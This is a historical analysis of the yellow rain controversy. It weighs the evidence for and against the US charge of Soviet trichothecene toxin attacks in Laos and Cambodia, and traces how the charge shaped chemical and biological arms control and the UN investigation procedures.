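In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in US Army medical intelligence, proposed that the poisons in yellow rain were trichothecene mycotoxins, which certain moulds produce on grain. These toxins stop cells from making protein, so they do most damage to fast-growing tissue such as skin, bone marrow and the lining of the gut. Soviet scientists had studied them closely, because thousands of people in the Orenburg district died in 1944 after eating bread made from mouldy grain. Watson had a leaf and stem sample from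 Cambodia sent to Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, who reported three trichothecenes in it.

*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) uses declassified memos to trace how this one result became a public accusation. A Thai army officer had handed over the plants in March 1981. They reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water, though the soldiers had seen no aircraft spraying or chemical shells. An embassy doctor who examined patients blamed malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue. According to a note sent with the sample, mould was growing on it. When the State Department asked to make the finding public, Watson and her colleagues thought the request "ill-advised" without further tests. Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, advised Secretary of State Alexander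 Haig to keep the finding from the press for the moment to secure "the maximum impact". Haig announced it in a speech in West Berlin on 13 September.

Haig said that the United States had "physical evidence" of three potent mycotoxins that did not occur naturally in the region. A secret intelligence estimate of February 1982 and Haig's report to Congress that March made the full charge that the Soviet Union had developed trichothecenes as weapons and had supplied them, or the knowledge to make them, to Laos and Vietnam. They said that Lao and Vietnamese forces were using the toxins on Hmong villages and Cambodian resistance fighters, and that Soviet forces were using chemical weapons in Afghanistan. Tucker gives the claimed totals up to December 1981 as 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos, and 124 attacks and 981 deaths in Cambodia. The estimate conceded that the evidence of the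 Soviet role was not "proof in the scientific sense", but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

### What refugees said when investigators asked again

No Western observer saw any of the alleged attacks in Laos or Cambodia, so the charge depended heavily on interviews. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) examines how officials conducted them. Neither author was neutral. Matthew Meselson, who had also investigated Sverdlovsk, was the charge's leading critic, and Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist in chemical and biological weapons, had worked with him on the issue from early on. But their account quotes the government's own telegrams at length.

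Four US Army medical specialists went to the Thai camps in October 1979. Their interpreters picked only refugees who said they had witnessed a chemical attack, which excluded anyone who might have disputed the stories. The questionnaire began by asking about the person's health "prior to this incident" and where they had been when it happened. Nearly all the accounts came from two camps run by former officers of the CIA's Hmong army, according to Tucker, and many refugees hoped that cooperating would help them get asylum.

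Haig's report said the interviews revealed a common set of symptoms that pointed to trichothecenes. Jeanne Guillemin, the sociologist who later went door to door in Sverdlovsk, checked the records of 217 interviews. Only 8% of the people mentioned bloody vomiting, 10% bloody diarrhoea and 21% rashes or blisters, and five people described the whole set.

In November 1983 a joint team from the Defense and State Departments, which included an army chemical officer, a physician, a diplomat and interpreters, began work in Thailand. They re-interviewed earlier witnesses and looked for other people who had been in the same place at the time. One man had said that he saw attacks on a village "with his own eyes" and watched six people die. When the team asked how he could have seen this while he was fighting in the distant jungle, he said that others had told him about it. A woman whom a British nurse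 had recorded as a victim denied ever experiencing a chemical attack. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, said he had never seen any sign of one.

The dates were unreliable too. Three families who had lived ten metres apart gave dates for the same attack that differed by more than four months. The team noted that the Hmong measured time by seasons, yet the 1979 interviews had often recorded an exact day. The refugees had probably given exact dates because the interviewers pressed for them.

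The team also looked for medical evidence. It investigated 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and confirmed none. Its doctors attributed the symptoms of supposed gas victims to explosions, smoke, heat or battle fatigue. In November 1985 it told Washington that the information about yellow rain in Laos was "too incomplete or implausible" to support any conclusion. The government never made this public. Meselson and Robinson learned of it from telegrams released under the Freedom of Information Act.

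Army medical intelligence replied that the attacks had largely stopped by 1983, so the team had arrived too late. In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), Rebecca Katz, a public health researcher, and Burton Singer, a demographer and epidemiologist, placed more trust in testimony from before 1983, because refugees later knew that being a victim could bring benefits. That is a reason to distrust new claims made after 1983, but much less of a reason to distrust retractions, since someone hoping for asylum had nothing to gain by withdrawing a story. However, the telegrams describe only a few retractions, so they cast doubt on the interviews as a whole without proving that every witness was mistaken.

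### The search for toxins in leaves and powder

After Haig's speech, several government laboratories tried to reproduce the Minnesota result. Joseph Rosen, a food chemist at Rutgers University, had reported trichothecenes in a yellow powder that ABC News obtained from a refugee camp. The results below are mostly as Meselson and Robinson report them.

| Laboratory | Material from alleged attacks | Trichothecenes reported |
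|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | Plants, powder, water, blood, urine and tissue | In five environmental samples and about 20 people |
| Rutgers University | One yellow powder and tissue from an autopsy | In both |
| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental samples | None |
| Porton Down, United Kingdom | About 50 environmental and 20 biomedical samples | None |
| Swedish defence laboratory | About 50 samples | None |
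| French defence laboratory | Number not given | None |

The laboratories mainly used gas chromatography, which separates the compounds in a sample, with mass spectrometry, which identifies them by the masses of their fragments. The method is powerful, but at a few parts per million a similar compound, or a trace left on the glassware, can produce a false positive. The Army laboratory and Porton Down found that they needed new glassware for every analysis. Contamination was a risk in Mirocha's laboratory because it had published more than twenty papers in the previous four years on research that used much larger amounts of the same toxins.

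The best test came from a yellow powder from Phu Bia, known as C-168-81. Minnesota reported 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2, its highest reading for any sample. The Army and Porton Down both analysed portions of the same powder with methods that should have detected a few parts per million, and neither found any.

Even the Minnesota figure is hard to square with mass poisoning. Tucker gives the lethal dose of T-2 by mouth as about 35 milligrams for a 70 kg man. At 143 milligrams per kilogram, he would have to swallow

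35 ÷ 143 ≈ 0.24 kg

or about a quarter of a kilogram of powder. T-2 can also do harm through the lungs and skin, and the fresh material might have been stronger, so this doesn't settle the matter by itself.

The charge's defenders argued that the toxins had decayed before the government laboratories tested for them. A US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes placed on vegetation disappeared from the leaf surface in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson answered that pure T-2 is stable, and that nobody had shown that it decays in samples stored as these were. The Navy finding also creates a problem for the original charge, because Mirocha tested the Cambodian leaves about four months after the Thai officer handed them over, and by the same argument he should have found very little. A defender could reply, though only as a guess, that he had detected the last traces of a much heavier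 dose.

There were also too few comparison samples. Ashton, Meselson, Robinson and colleagues (1983), in *Origin of Yellow Rain*, counted six positive environmental samples among more than 60 from alleged attack sites, and none among 16 controls from elsewhere. Suppose the toxins were equally common in both places. The probability that all six positives would fall among the attack samples by chance, taking 63 of those, is

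C(63,6) ÷ C(79,6) ≈ 0.24

or about one in four. The clean controls therefore told investigators very little. At least nine of them also came from a different season, which matters for anything that grows on plants.

At first Meselson and his colleagues thought the toxins were real but natural. In their 1983 letter they noted that 23 of 26 positive samples, environmental and biomedical, came from the end of the dry season, and suggested that people had eaten mouldy food. Some evidence supported this. Canadian investigators found trichothecenes in the blood of 5 of 270 people in Thailand who had not claimed exposure, and in 1987 Porton Down reported them in Thai food crops. Watson objected that the Canadians had tested Bangkok soldiers who ate refrigerated food, on which moulds can make T-2, and that Thai moulds grown in the laboratory rarely produced the toxins. As negative results accumulated,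 the critics began to favour laboratory error. Either explanation weakened the charge, but the change shows that the critics had no settled explanation for the positive results.

Governments were slow to publish their negative results. In June 1982 the British government told the House of Lords that it believed chemical weapons, "probably including mycotoxins", had been used. It didn't disclose until May 1986 that Porton Down had found no trichothecenes. In 1983 the French foreign minister claimed "firm and convincing evidence" of toxin warfare, but France's defence laboratory never confirmed it.

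### Blood, urine and the missing controls

Mirocha also reported trichothecenes in blood and urine from alleged victims, which looked like the most direct evidence of poisoning. But refugees from Laos had walked for weeks to reach the camps, and T-2 leaves the blood quickly. Ashton and colleagues cited animal studies that suggested a half-life of a few hours. If it were six hours, one week would be 28 half-lives, leaving

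1 ÷ 2²⁸ ≈ 1 part in 270 million

of the original amount. Most of the blood samples that tested positive for T-2 dated from one to ten weeks after the alleged attack. A US Army study of monkeys in 1988 found that even HT-2, the substance T-2 breaks down into, was useful as a sign of poisoning only for the first six hours. If the toxins were in the blood at all, people had probably taken them in long after any attack.

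The autopsy evidence had a similar problem. Mirocha and Rosen each reported high levels of trichothecenes in tissue from a dead Cambodian fighter, one of the few findings that two laboratories shared. But according to Ashton and colleagues, the autopsy was done five weeks after the alleged attack, and most of the T-2 was in the stomach and intestines, along with a second mould poison. Ashton's group thought he had eaten mouldy food in the last day or two of his life. Army specialists suggested that he had inhaled large particles and then swallowed them, which could explain where the toxin was but not why it was still there after five weeks.

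Only nine people had been reported as controls by 1983. They apparently weren't ill, and nobody had matched their diets to those of the alleged victims. Mirocha analysed more than 250 control samples in all, according to Meselson, but published few of the results.

Two later accounts of the controls contradict each other. Katz and Singer say that laboratories tested 146 alleged victims, of whom 26 were positive, and that every control was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite an April 1987 report from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center that lists 146 people as controls, 24 of them positive, and concludes that the blood and urine "cannot be used as evidence" of mycotoxin weapons. Because both accounts use the figure 146, someone may have confused victims with controls, but it isn't clear who. If both counts are right and describe different people, 18% of alleged victims and 16% of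 controls tested positive, and the test was almost worthless. Meselson and Robinson called for an audit of the original laboratory records. Investigators can't repeat the tests because, according to Katz and Singer, the samples have since been destroyed.

The intelligence center's rules for counting a positive result also made the evidence less independent than it looked. A positive blood test counted only if a positive urine test or a highly credible intelligence report of an attack supported it. Where analysts relied on the intelligence report, the blood result couldn't serve as separate confirmation of the attack.

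### Pilots, prisoners and secret reports

Haig's report relied on a Lao pilot who had defected to Thailand. The defector said he had fired rockets that released coloured smoke at Hmong targets, and he "surmised" that the smoke was poison. A US Air Force pilot questioned him again, concluded that the rockets were very unlikely to have carried chemical agents, and suspected that they had scattered small metal darts. The embassy sent this assessment to Washington in January 1981, more than a year before the report came out.

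Other defectors described Soviet help with chemical weapons, according to Tucker, and press reports mentioned intercepted messages and satellite images of chemical depots. But Merle Pribbenow, a CIA officer who served in Southeast Asia from 1981 to 1983, later wrote that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese defectors and prisoners he and his colleagues questioned knew anything about yellow rain, including some who had fought in the battles where the weapons had supposedly been used. He said that senior officials and analysts in Washington "did not like the answer".

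Nobody recovered a chemical munition either. In more than half of the 60 interviews summarised in Haig's report, interviewees mentioned rockets, and refugees brought out many samples of the supposed poison, but no rocket, shell or fragment tested positive. Meselson and Robinson estimated how much toxin the attacks would have needed. Inhaled T-2 is about as lethal as phosgene, a gas used in the First World War, and military tables list 7 to 70 grams of phosgene per square metre as the amount needed to cause 30% casualties. For a village 100 metres square, that is 70 to 700 kg. Hundreds of rocket attacks on that scale should have left a great deal of debris.

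Haig's report also said that intelligence showed military activity at the time and place of every incident involving lethal agents. Katz and Singer found that more than 60% of the cases from 1979 to 1982 matched known battles and flight paths. These matches are hard to interpret without knowing how often a randomly chosen place and week would also have matched. The Hmong around Phu Bia were under frequent attack, so a false report of poison would often have coincided with a real flight. The unreliable dates weaken this evidence further.

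Officials said stronger evidence remained secret. Tucker asked for the censored parts of the 1982 estimate to be released, but was refused. He concluded that the burden of proof now lay with those who said such evidence existed.

### The bee explanation

US officials received their first samples of yellow rain in 1979, but nobody identified the main ingredient until January 1982, when a scientist at Porton Down looked at a sample under an ordinary microscope and saw pollen. Laboratories in several other countries found the same, and at least 100 samples of yellow spots and powder from alleged attacks consisted mainly of pollen.

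American officials said that the Soviet Union had added the pollen deliberately. Watson called the combination a "very clever mixture" and said that the wet agent would carry toxins through the skin and that, once it dried, people would breathe in the pollen with toxin on it. But the dried spots showed no tendency to break up into dust.

Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A factory-made agent sprayed from a tank should have been much more uniform. In April 1983 Meselson helped organise a meeting of government and university experts, who agreed that bees must be involved but couldn't say how. They telephoned Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied honeybees in Thailand, and he recognised from their description that the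 spots were bee droppings.

Bees digest the protein and fat inside pollen grains and excrete the empty shells. The pollen grains in yellow rain were also empty, including those in the powder that Rosen had found positive. Ashton and colleagues found that 43 droppings from an Asian honeybee averaged 3.3 mm across, and 25 spots from an alleged attack in Laos averaged 3.2 mm. Both the droppings and the spots contained bee hairs. Government investigators in six countries later found that the samples also matched droppings from wild Asian honeybees in the concentration and types of pollen.

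It was still unclear whether bees could produce anything like a shower. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and Pongthep Akratanakul, a Thai bee specialist, saw it happen near Chiang Mai. Large numbers of bees left their nests, flew almost too high to see, and for several minutes dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The following month the Defense and State team went looking for showers, and its doctor and Hmong interpreter were caught in one. The team had difficulty seeing the bees, even though they were only 40 to 50 feet up.

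People had made the same mistake elsewhere. In 1976 villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu reported showers they called yellow rain, and some refused food and water because they feared poison from aircraft. Scientists from Nanjing University found no illness connected with the showers and traced them to bees.

Bee droppings explain the yellow material, including how it fell, why it contained pollen and why the spots differed. They also make the testimony less credible, because people who described a deadly yellow rain had handed in harmless droppings as samples of it. But they don't explain why anyone fell ill or died. Meselson and Robinson attribute the illnesses and deaths to disease, ordinary weapons, smoke and riot-control agents such as tear gas, and suggest that people connected real suffering with strange showers. All of these causes were present, but nobody has shown which of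 them caused which deaths.

### The case that something was used

Tucker thought the US investigation was badly flawed but considered the larger question open. Critics of the bee theory had asked why the reports came only from places where Soviet-backed forces were fighting rebels, even though bees had flown over the region for centuries. Meselson replied that the reports depended on who was asking. Refugees told stories and handed over samples when American officials visited the camps. The Jiangsu episode also weakens the objection, because villagers there feared poison in peacetime.

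Tucker also raised the possibility that an incapacitating chemical had harmed the very young and the very old in Laos. US military records from 1968 and 1969 describe four incidents in which North Vietnamese or Viet Cong forces seem to have used an unidentified chemical of this kind on American troops. Such a chemical could explain the illnesses without trichothecenes, but Tucker had no direct evidence that anyone used one in Laos.

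Katz and Singer made the most systematic case for chemical attacks, using 8,529 declassified pages. They divided the evidence into 12 blocks, such as medical records, autopsies and interviews, and ranked each for reliability and for how well it supported three hypotheses. On a ten-point scale, intentional attack averaged 7.64, natural causes 5.42, and fabrication or confusion 3. They concluded that lethal chemical or toxin weapons had been used in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, though they couldn't identify the agent, the intent or the source.

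Their strongest material covers evidence that the bee theory leaves out. The declassified files contain photographs and medical records that they judged more consistent with poisoning than with any known local disease. Yellow was the colour given in only 57% of the reports that mentioned one. They counted 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan, where these bees aren't known to live. In 1980, a Dutch journalist reportedly filmed a Soviet helicopter dropping canisters on an Afghan village and developed blisters after entering it.

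The scoring is less persuasive. Katz and Singer first tried it on cases with known answers (Sverdlovsk, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law and Order*), and they acknowledge that a researcher's bias could greatly affect the results. Several blocks of evidence, including the attack data, the Hmong interviews and the coincidences between countries, draw partly on the same refugee accounts, so the method can count those accounts more than once. It also treats detailed reports of attacks as strong support for real attacks and no support for rumour, although rumours and leading questions can also produce detailed reports. The likelihood ratio depends on how likely such reports are under each hypothesis. The method scores natural causes and confusion as separate hypotheses, although the critics' explanation combines them, and none of its three hypotheses includes laboratory error.

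Meselson and Robinson's chapter came out a year later and didn't mention this analysis. Singer's complaint that Meselson never published a refutation is fair, because the medical files deserved an answer.

The dispute reached a wider public in September 2012, when the American radio programme *Radiolab* presented yellow rain as bee droppings. Its hosts interviewed Eng Yang, a Hmong man who described himself as a survivor, with his niece, the writer Kao Kalia Yang, as interpreter. They challenged his account, and one of them called it hearsay. In *Ignorance as Bias* (2017), Paul Hillmer and Mary Ann Yang objected that the programme had left out scientific evidence against the bee theory, including Katz and Singer's work. Eng Yang had also said that the Hmong harvested honey and knew what bee droppings looked like, but the programme didn't translate the remark. Hillmer disclosed that he had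 put the producers in touch with Kao Kalia Yang and regretted it. He and Mary Ann Yang describe themselves as agnostic about yellow rain.

They were right that the broadcast presented an explanation of the samples as though it also explained the deaths, and that the evidence on whether Hmong people recognise bee droppings is anecdotal. Meselson's group and the US team showed droppings to refugees, some of whom identified them as the poison, but neither group published a controlled test. However, Akratanakul, who had studied bees for years, said he had never noticed such deposits before the controversy, and what the samples were made of doesn't depend on who could recognise them.

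The US Army and Porton Down had tested some 300 environmental samples for mycotoxins, so Hillmer and Yang are wrong to write that nothing was tested to exclude them. They also quote Mirocha, who stands by his results and points to Meselson's mistake over Sverdlovsk. Meselson had accepted the tainted-meat story there, which is a good reason to check his work, and government scientists in several countries had checked his work on yellow rain.

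### Shown false, or only not shown

The claim that the yellow spots and powders were a weapon has been shown to be false. The claim that the weapon was a trichothecene has lost nearly all its support, because it rests on positive test results that other laboratories couldn't reproduce and on blood samples taken too late. No one has shown that the Soviet Union supplied such a weapon. Ken Alibek, who defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme, doubted that anyone could have made large amounts of mycotoxins without his knowing, though he didn't know about every part of the programme.

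Whether anyone used any lethal chemical at all is a separate question. Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used chemical or biological weapons in Laos or Cambodia, apart from riot-control agents. Katz and Singer answer such arguments by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but it can be when one would expect to find the evidence. After hundreds of lethal attacks over several years, someone should have found munitions, prisoners who knew about the attacks and at least one clear medical case. Their absence counts heavily against a campaign on the scale that Haig described, but much less against a few small attacks with an unknown chemical in remote mountains, which might have left no trace that anyone could find. Katz and Singer's own conclusion doesn't establish Haig's charge either, because he named both the agent and the supplier.

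The US government did not withdraw the charge as the evidence for it was discredited. President Reagan included it in his first report to Congress on Soviet treaty violations in 1984, and his administration was still repeating it in 1987. In 1991 Robert Gates, then nominated to head the CIA, told the Senate that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan had been "false". As of 2001, Tucker had found no retraction of the claims about Southeast Asia, and Meselson and Robinson wrote in 2008 that the charges "were not withdrawn". Watson and two other intelligence analysts who had worked on the case told Tucker between 1996 and 2000 that they stood by their conclusions.

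### How the investigation could have gone better

The governments of Laos and Vietnam kept United Nations investigators away from the alleged attack sites, which made any inquiry harder. But Meselson and Robinson's lessons are about what American officials could have done without access to the sites.

The first is to check testimony before relying on it. Interviewers should avoid leading questions, separate what people saw from what they heard, interview the same witnesses more than once, and question others who were there, including those who report nothing unusual. The United States began doing this only in late 1983, two years after making the accusation.

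The second is to hold laboratory work to the standard of a criminal case. In a 1986 letter to Scientific American, Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues listed three requirements: independent confirmation of important results, proper controls with full disclosure, and samples whose history is secure. They argued the Minnesota work met none of them. Some of this takes time. The US Army didn't have a method it considered reliable until October 1982, thirteen months after Haig's speech. Waiting might have left people exposed if the attacks had been real, and Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, defended the charge on those grounds. But the government could have expressed concern and demanded access without claiming to know what the poison was and where it came from.

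Meselson and Robinson's last lesson is to let outsiders criticise the hypothesis. According to Robinson and colleagues, the administration set its policy without asking the president's science adviser, the Defense Science Board or the National Academy of Sciences to assess the evidence. Seeley identified the yellow spots from a telephone description, nearly four years after refugees had given the first samples of them to American officials.

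## What the two disputes did to arms control

The United States first asked the Soviet government about Sverdlovsk on 17 March 1980, four days before the end of the first conference to review the Biological Weapons Convention. For the rest of the decade, officials cited Sverdlovsk, yellow rain or both in arguments over chemical weapons talks, new American weapons and ways of investigating violations. The charges clearly affected some of these arguments, but in others governments were already moving in the same direction for different reasons.

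### The exchange of March 1980

The conference opened in Geneva on 3 March. The treaty required members to meet five years after it took effect to check that they were achieving its purposes. On 17 March the American ambassador in Moscow met a deputy foreign minister about the outbreak, and the State Department soon spoke publicly of "disturbing indications" of a violation.

The Soviet reply came on the morning of 20 March. Viktor Komplektov, head of the Foreign Ministry's USA department, insisted on seeing an American diplomat before noon, and the embassy guessed that he wanted to release the text to the press. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) contains a translation. Komplektov acknowledged "an ordinary outbreak, arising from natural causes" among animals, and said that people had caught intestinal anthrax from meat sold without veterinary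 checks. He said that the press had carried warnings and that there had been no quarantine. He argued that the outbreak therefore had nothing to do with the Convention and that the Americans had no basis for raising it.

In the rest of the statement, Soviet officials questioned American motives. They said someone wanted "to cast a shadow on the efficacy of the Convention" and was doing so during the conference. The Americans had asked about an accident at a military site, but the reply did not mention any military site. Soviet officials admitted what was too widely known to deny, gave a cause that no outsider could check, and treated the question as an attack on the treaty.

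The American diplomat answered that the evidence had been growing and that his government had to raise the matter before the conference ended. Seeing him to the door, Komplektov complained that everything the ambassador had said on 17 March had appeared in the newspapers within 24 hours. His complaint about the leaks was fair, but a government with nothing to hide might have resented them just as much, so we can't infer from his anger how people in Sverdlovsk had caught anthrax.

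According to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*, a State Department spokesman called the Soviet explanation "plausible", but senior American officials later said they were not satisfied with it. Tass accused the United States of inventing the charge as an excuse to stockpile its own biological weapons. In Geneva, the Soviet delegate said the West was suffering from a different epidemic, "anti-Soviet hysteria", brought on by the invasion of Afghanistan.

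The conference adopted its final declaration on 21 March without mentioning Sverdlovsk. The delegates worked by consensus, so the Soviet delegation could have blocked any sentence about it. They agreed that any member could request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all members. Sweden had wanted, but didn't get, a committee that could establish the facts before a complaint reached the Security Council, where the accused might hold a veto. Sweden had criticised the complaint procedure for years, so the modest step on consultation probably owed little to the Sverdlovsk charge, which the United States had raised four days earlier.

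The United States never called a meeting of experts under the new procedure over Sverdlovsk or yellow rain. Jean Pascal Zanders (2022) of The Trench, a disarmament research group, counts only two requests for such a meeting in the treaty's history, by Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022. No state had taken a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI by September 1991 either, according to the BWC Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992). For a decade, American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty without using either of its formal remedies. The Soviet veto explains why they avoided the Council, but not why they never called a meeting of experts, which no single state could have vetoed, although it could have reached conclusions only by consensus.

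### The chemical weapons talks

In the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were also negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The talks had run into trouble before anyone in Washington had heard of the outbreak. On 12 April 1979, ten days after the spores escaped, American negotiators ended the ninth round and reported "little or no progress" in key areas, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1979). They also thought an earlier understanding about toxins was breaking down.

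In the *Preface* to a volume of Carter-era arms control documents, the US State Department historian Chris Tudda names two obstacles to the arms control talks. The two sides couldn't agree on how to identify incapacitating chemicals, and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept the on-site inspections that the United States considered essential. Tudda adds that Sverdlovsk and the reports of chemical attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia "particularly affected" the talks.

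The charges didn't end the negotiations at once. The American and Soviet governments submitted a joint progress report on 7 July 1980, nearly four months after the exchange in Moscow, and that autumn the American delegate told the UN General Assembly that the negotiations were continuing. But no further round took place, and Ronald Reagan didn't resume the talks after he took office the following January. His administration was hostile to much of the arms control it had inherited, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had already damaged relations. The charges gave opponents of the talks another argument and made it harder to trust Soviet promises without inspections, but they probably didn't stop a treaty that was otherwise within reach.

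Other governments used the same reports to argue for a faster ban. Burma's delegate told the General Assembly in 1980 that talks on a total ban were more urgent whether or not anyone could substantiate the reports, according to the UN disarmament yearbook (1981). The Netherlands supported an investigation partly because it would put into practice a procedure for verifying the use of chemical weapons. Negotiators completed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections on member states' territory, in 1992. By then Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. Those attacks did far more to show why a ban was needed than the disputed reports from Laos.

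### The reports to Congress

In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress the first of a series of reports it had requested on Soviet violations of arms control agreements. In it, his administration accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme and of helping to make, supply and use toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The National Security Archive describes how American officials combined Sverdlovsk and yellow rain into a single case that Moscow was breaking the biological weapons ban.

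US officials weakened their true charge about Sverdlovsk by joining it to the yellow rain charge. The Soviet biological weapons programme was real, but by 1984 scientists were already arguing in public that yellow rain was bee droppings. Anyone persuaded by those scientists had some reason to doubt what the same officials said about anthrax. The two charges rested on separate evidence, so an error in one should have counted against the other only to the extent that it showed the officials were careless.

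Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who had advised the US government during the treaty's negotiation, visited Moscow in October 1986. In his memo *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance* (1986), he judged the tainted-meat account "very likely to be true". He advised Washington to stop presenting the epidemic as important evidence of a violation and to press Moscow about its secret military facilities, which he called the central question. He also doubted that any amount of Soviet evidence would make people in Washington who had taken strong positions publicly reverse them. Lederberg was wrong about the meat, but he was right that the case against the facilities didn't depend on the epidemic. If the government had taken his advice, it would have dropped a correct charge but still pursued the programme behind it.

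The reports also supported a major change in nuclear policy. In May 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The violations relevant to that decision concerned missiles and the encryption of missile-test data. The toxin charge added to a general picture of Soviet cheating, but the decision probably did not depend on it.

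### New American chemical weapons

A binary chemical weapon holds two fairly harmless ingredients that mix in flight to make a nerve agent, so it is safer to store and transport than older shells. The United States had made no chemical weapons since 1969, and the army wanted binary weapons to replace an ageing stockpile. Critics suspected that the yellow rain accusation was meant to win support for the new weapons.

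The order of events doesn't fit the simplest version of that suspicion. In 1980 the delegate of Soviet Byelorussia complained at the United Nations that the US House of Representatives had passed a military construction bill with money for binary weapons. The complaint came after the United States had asked about Sverdlovsk, but about a year before Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of using toxins. The binary weapons proposal also had independent support, including from people who feared the large Soviet chemical arsenal in Europe.

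In February 1982 Reagan told Congress that producing chemical weapons was essential to national security. The following month his administration published its main report on yellow rain, and the argument for production became linked to the allegations from Asia. Bowman (1982), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who updated a briefing for members until September 1983, considered the evidence from Asia "very strong" but listed as an open question whether it should influence the modernisation of American chemical weapons.

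Congress nevertheless refused to pay for production when the yellow rain charge was at its most credible. The House voted against the money in 1982, 1983 and 1984. Congress approved it, with conditions, in 1985, two years after scientists proposed the bee explanation. Production began in December 1987. If fear of yellow rain had driven the votes, one would expect Congress to have approved the money early and refused it later.

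The yellow rain charge may still have had an effect. In 1983 the Senate twice tied on nerve gas, and Vice President George Bush broke the tie each time, so an argument that swayed a single senator could have kept the proposal alive. Members gave many reasons for their votes, and the totals don't show which reasons persuaded which members. The documents show only that officials and analysts raised yellow rain in the debate over binary weapons, which had begun without it and was eventually settled when the charge was losing support.

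When Western states proposed a UN inquiry into chemical weapons use in 1980, Soviet allies including Viet Nam and Bulgaria tried to add passages condemning binary weapons. A General Assembly committee accepted their changes to the preamble by 34 votes to 25, with 58 abstentions. As in Moscow that March, an accused government and its allies responded to questions about their conduct by questioning American intentions, although this time the United States did have plans for the weapons in question.

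### The United Nations inquiry

The Carter administration expected a Soviet veto in the Security Council, so it took the reports of chemical attacks to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Eight countries sponsored the resolution, and New Zealand introduced it. Viet Nam's delegate said it was "an open secret" that the United States was behind the proposal. Bowman's briefing confirms that Washington had pushed for the inquiry.

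The resolution relied on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but provides no way to investigate an alleged breach. It was unclear whether the Protocol applied in Laos, Afghanistan and Cambodia, because they had not joined it and the Soviet Union had agreed to be bound only towards countries that had. Some lawyers argued that the ban on gas had become customary law and bound all countries. Bulgaria objected that an Assembly resolution couldn't add an inspection system to the Protocol and called the attempt a dangerous precedent.

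Viet Nam and its allies also wanted the inquiry to require the consent of the countries concerned. The committee rejected that amendment, along with their other changes to the operative text, by 35 votes to 30, with 52 abstentions. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 12 December 1980 by 78 votes to 17, with 36 abstentions. The main evidence at that time, nine months before Haig's speech, was still refugees' reports.

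In practice, the investigators still needed consent. Laos and Afghanistan refused to admit them, and Cambodian officials didn't offer safety guarantees that the investigators considered adequate. The investigators could visit only refugees and hospitals in Pakistan and Thailand. They reached no firm conclusion in 1981, and the Assembly asked them to continue for another year.

The US State Department's *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982), a cable sent just before publication, reproduces the UN experts' final conclusions. The experts had examined two Hmong refugees who said that yellow powder had fallen on them only two weeks earlier. Earlier inquiries had lacked such prompt tests. Two dermatologists helped establish that the men's skin complaint was a fungal infection at least three months old. The refugees' blood contained no detectable trichothecenes.

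Other findings were less clear. A refugee gave the experts granules that he said the enemy had used to poison food. They contained sand and carbofuran, a highly toxic pesticide, but were probably the same as a commercial product, and nobody could establish where they had come from. In one of two Thai villages where a yellow substance had appeared in February 1982, records showed a marked increase in skin complaints afterwards. The experts also thought there was fairly good circumstantial evidence that someone had used an irritant gas in Afghanistan's underground water channels.

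The experts concluded that they could not call the allegations proven, but that they "could not disregard" circumstantial evidence that someone had possibly used "some sort of toxic chemical substance" in some instances. Both sides could accept that wording. The experts had arrived late and had seen none of the alleged sites, so they would have been about as likely to reach this conclusion whether or not anyone had used poison, and it should have changed few minds.

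Part of the circumstantial evidence was also weaker than the experts knew. They accepted that the laboratory methods in the American submissions were adequate to identify trichothecenes, and asked only whether the toxins came from an attack or from nature. Government laboratories later failed to reproduce the American results, and the toxins were probably never there. The Soviet government, for its own reasons, had also accepted that they were present. In June 1982 it gave the UN a theory by Soviet scientists that American herbicides and napalm in Vietnam, together with the winds, had spread the mould that made the toxins.

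Unhappy with the result, the American delegation criticised the inquiry's "self-defeating standards of evidence", and Kenneth Adelman, the deputy delegate, said that the United States would let the inquiry lapse. The standards were reasonable, but the inquiry failed, mainly because the accused governments controlled the territory it needed to investigate.

### From yellow rain to the Secretary-General's Mechanism

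The same American delegation, together with France, Sweden and others, planned to ask the Secretary-General to keep a list of experts and laboratories that could investigate future cases at short notice. The General Assembly included this in resolution 37/98 D, adopted on 13 December 1982, ten days after the experts' report came out. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to investigate possible breaches of the Geneva Protocol reported by any member state, and to have experts draw up procedures. It was a direct response to the yellow rain inquiry, where investigators had started late and had to improvise.

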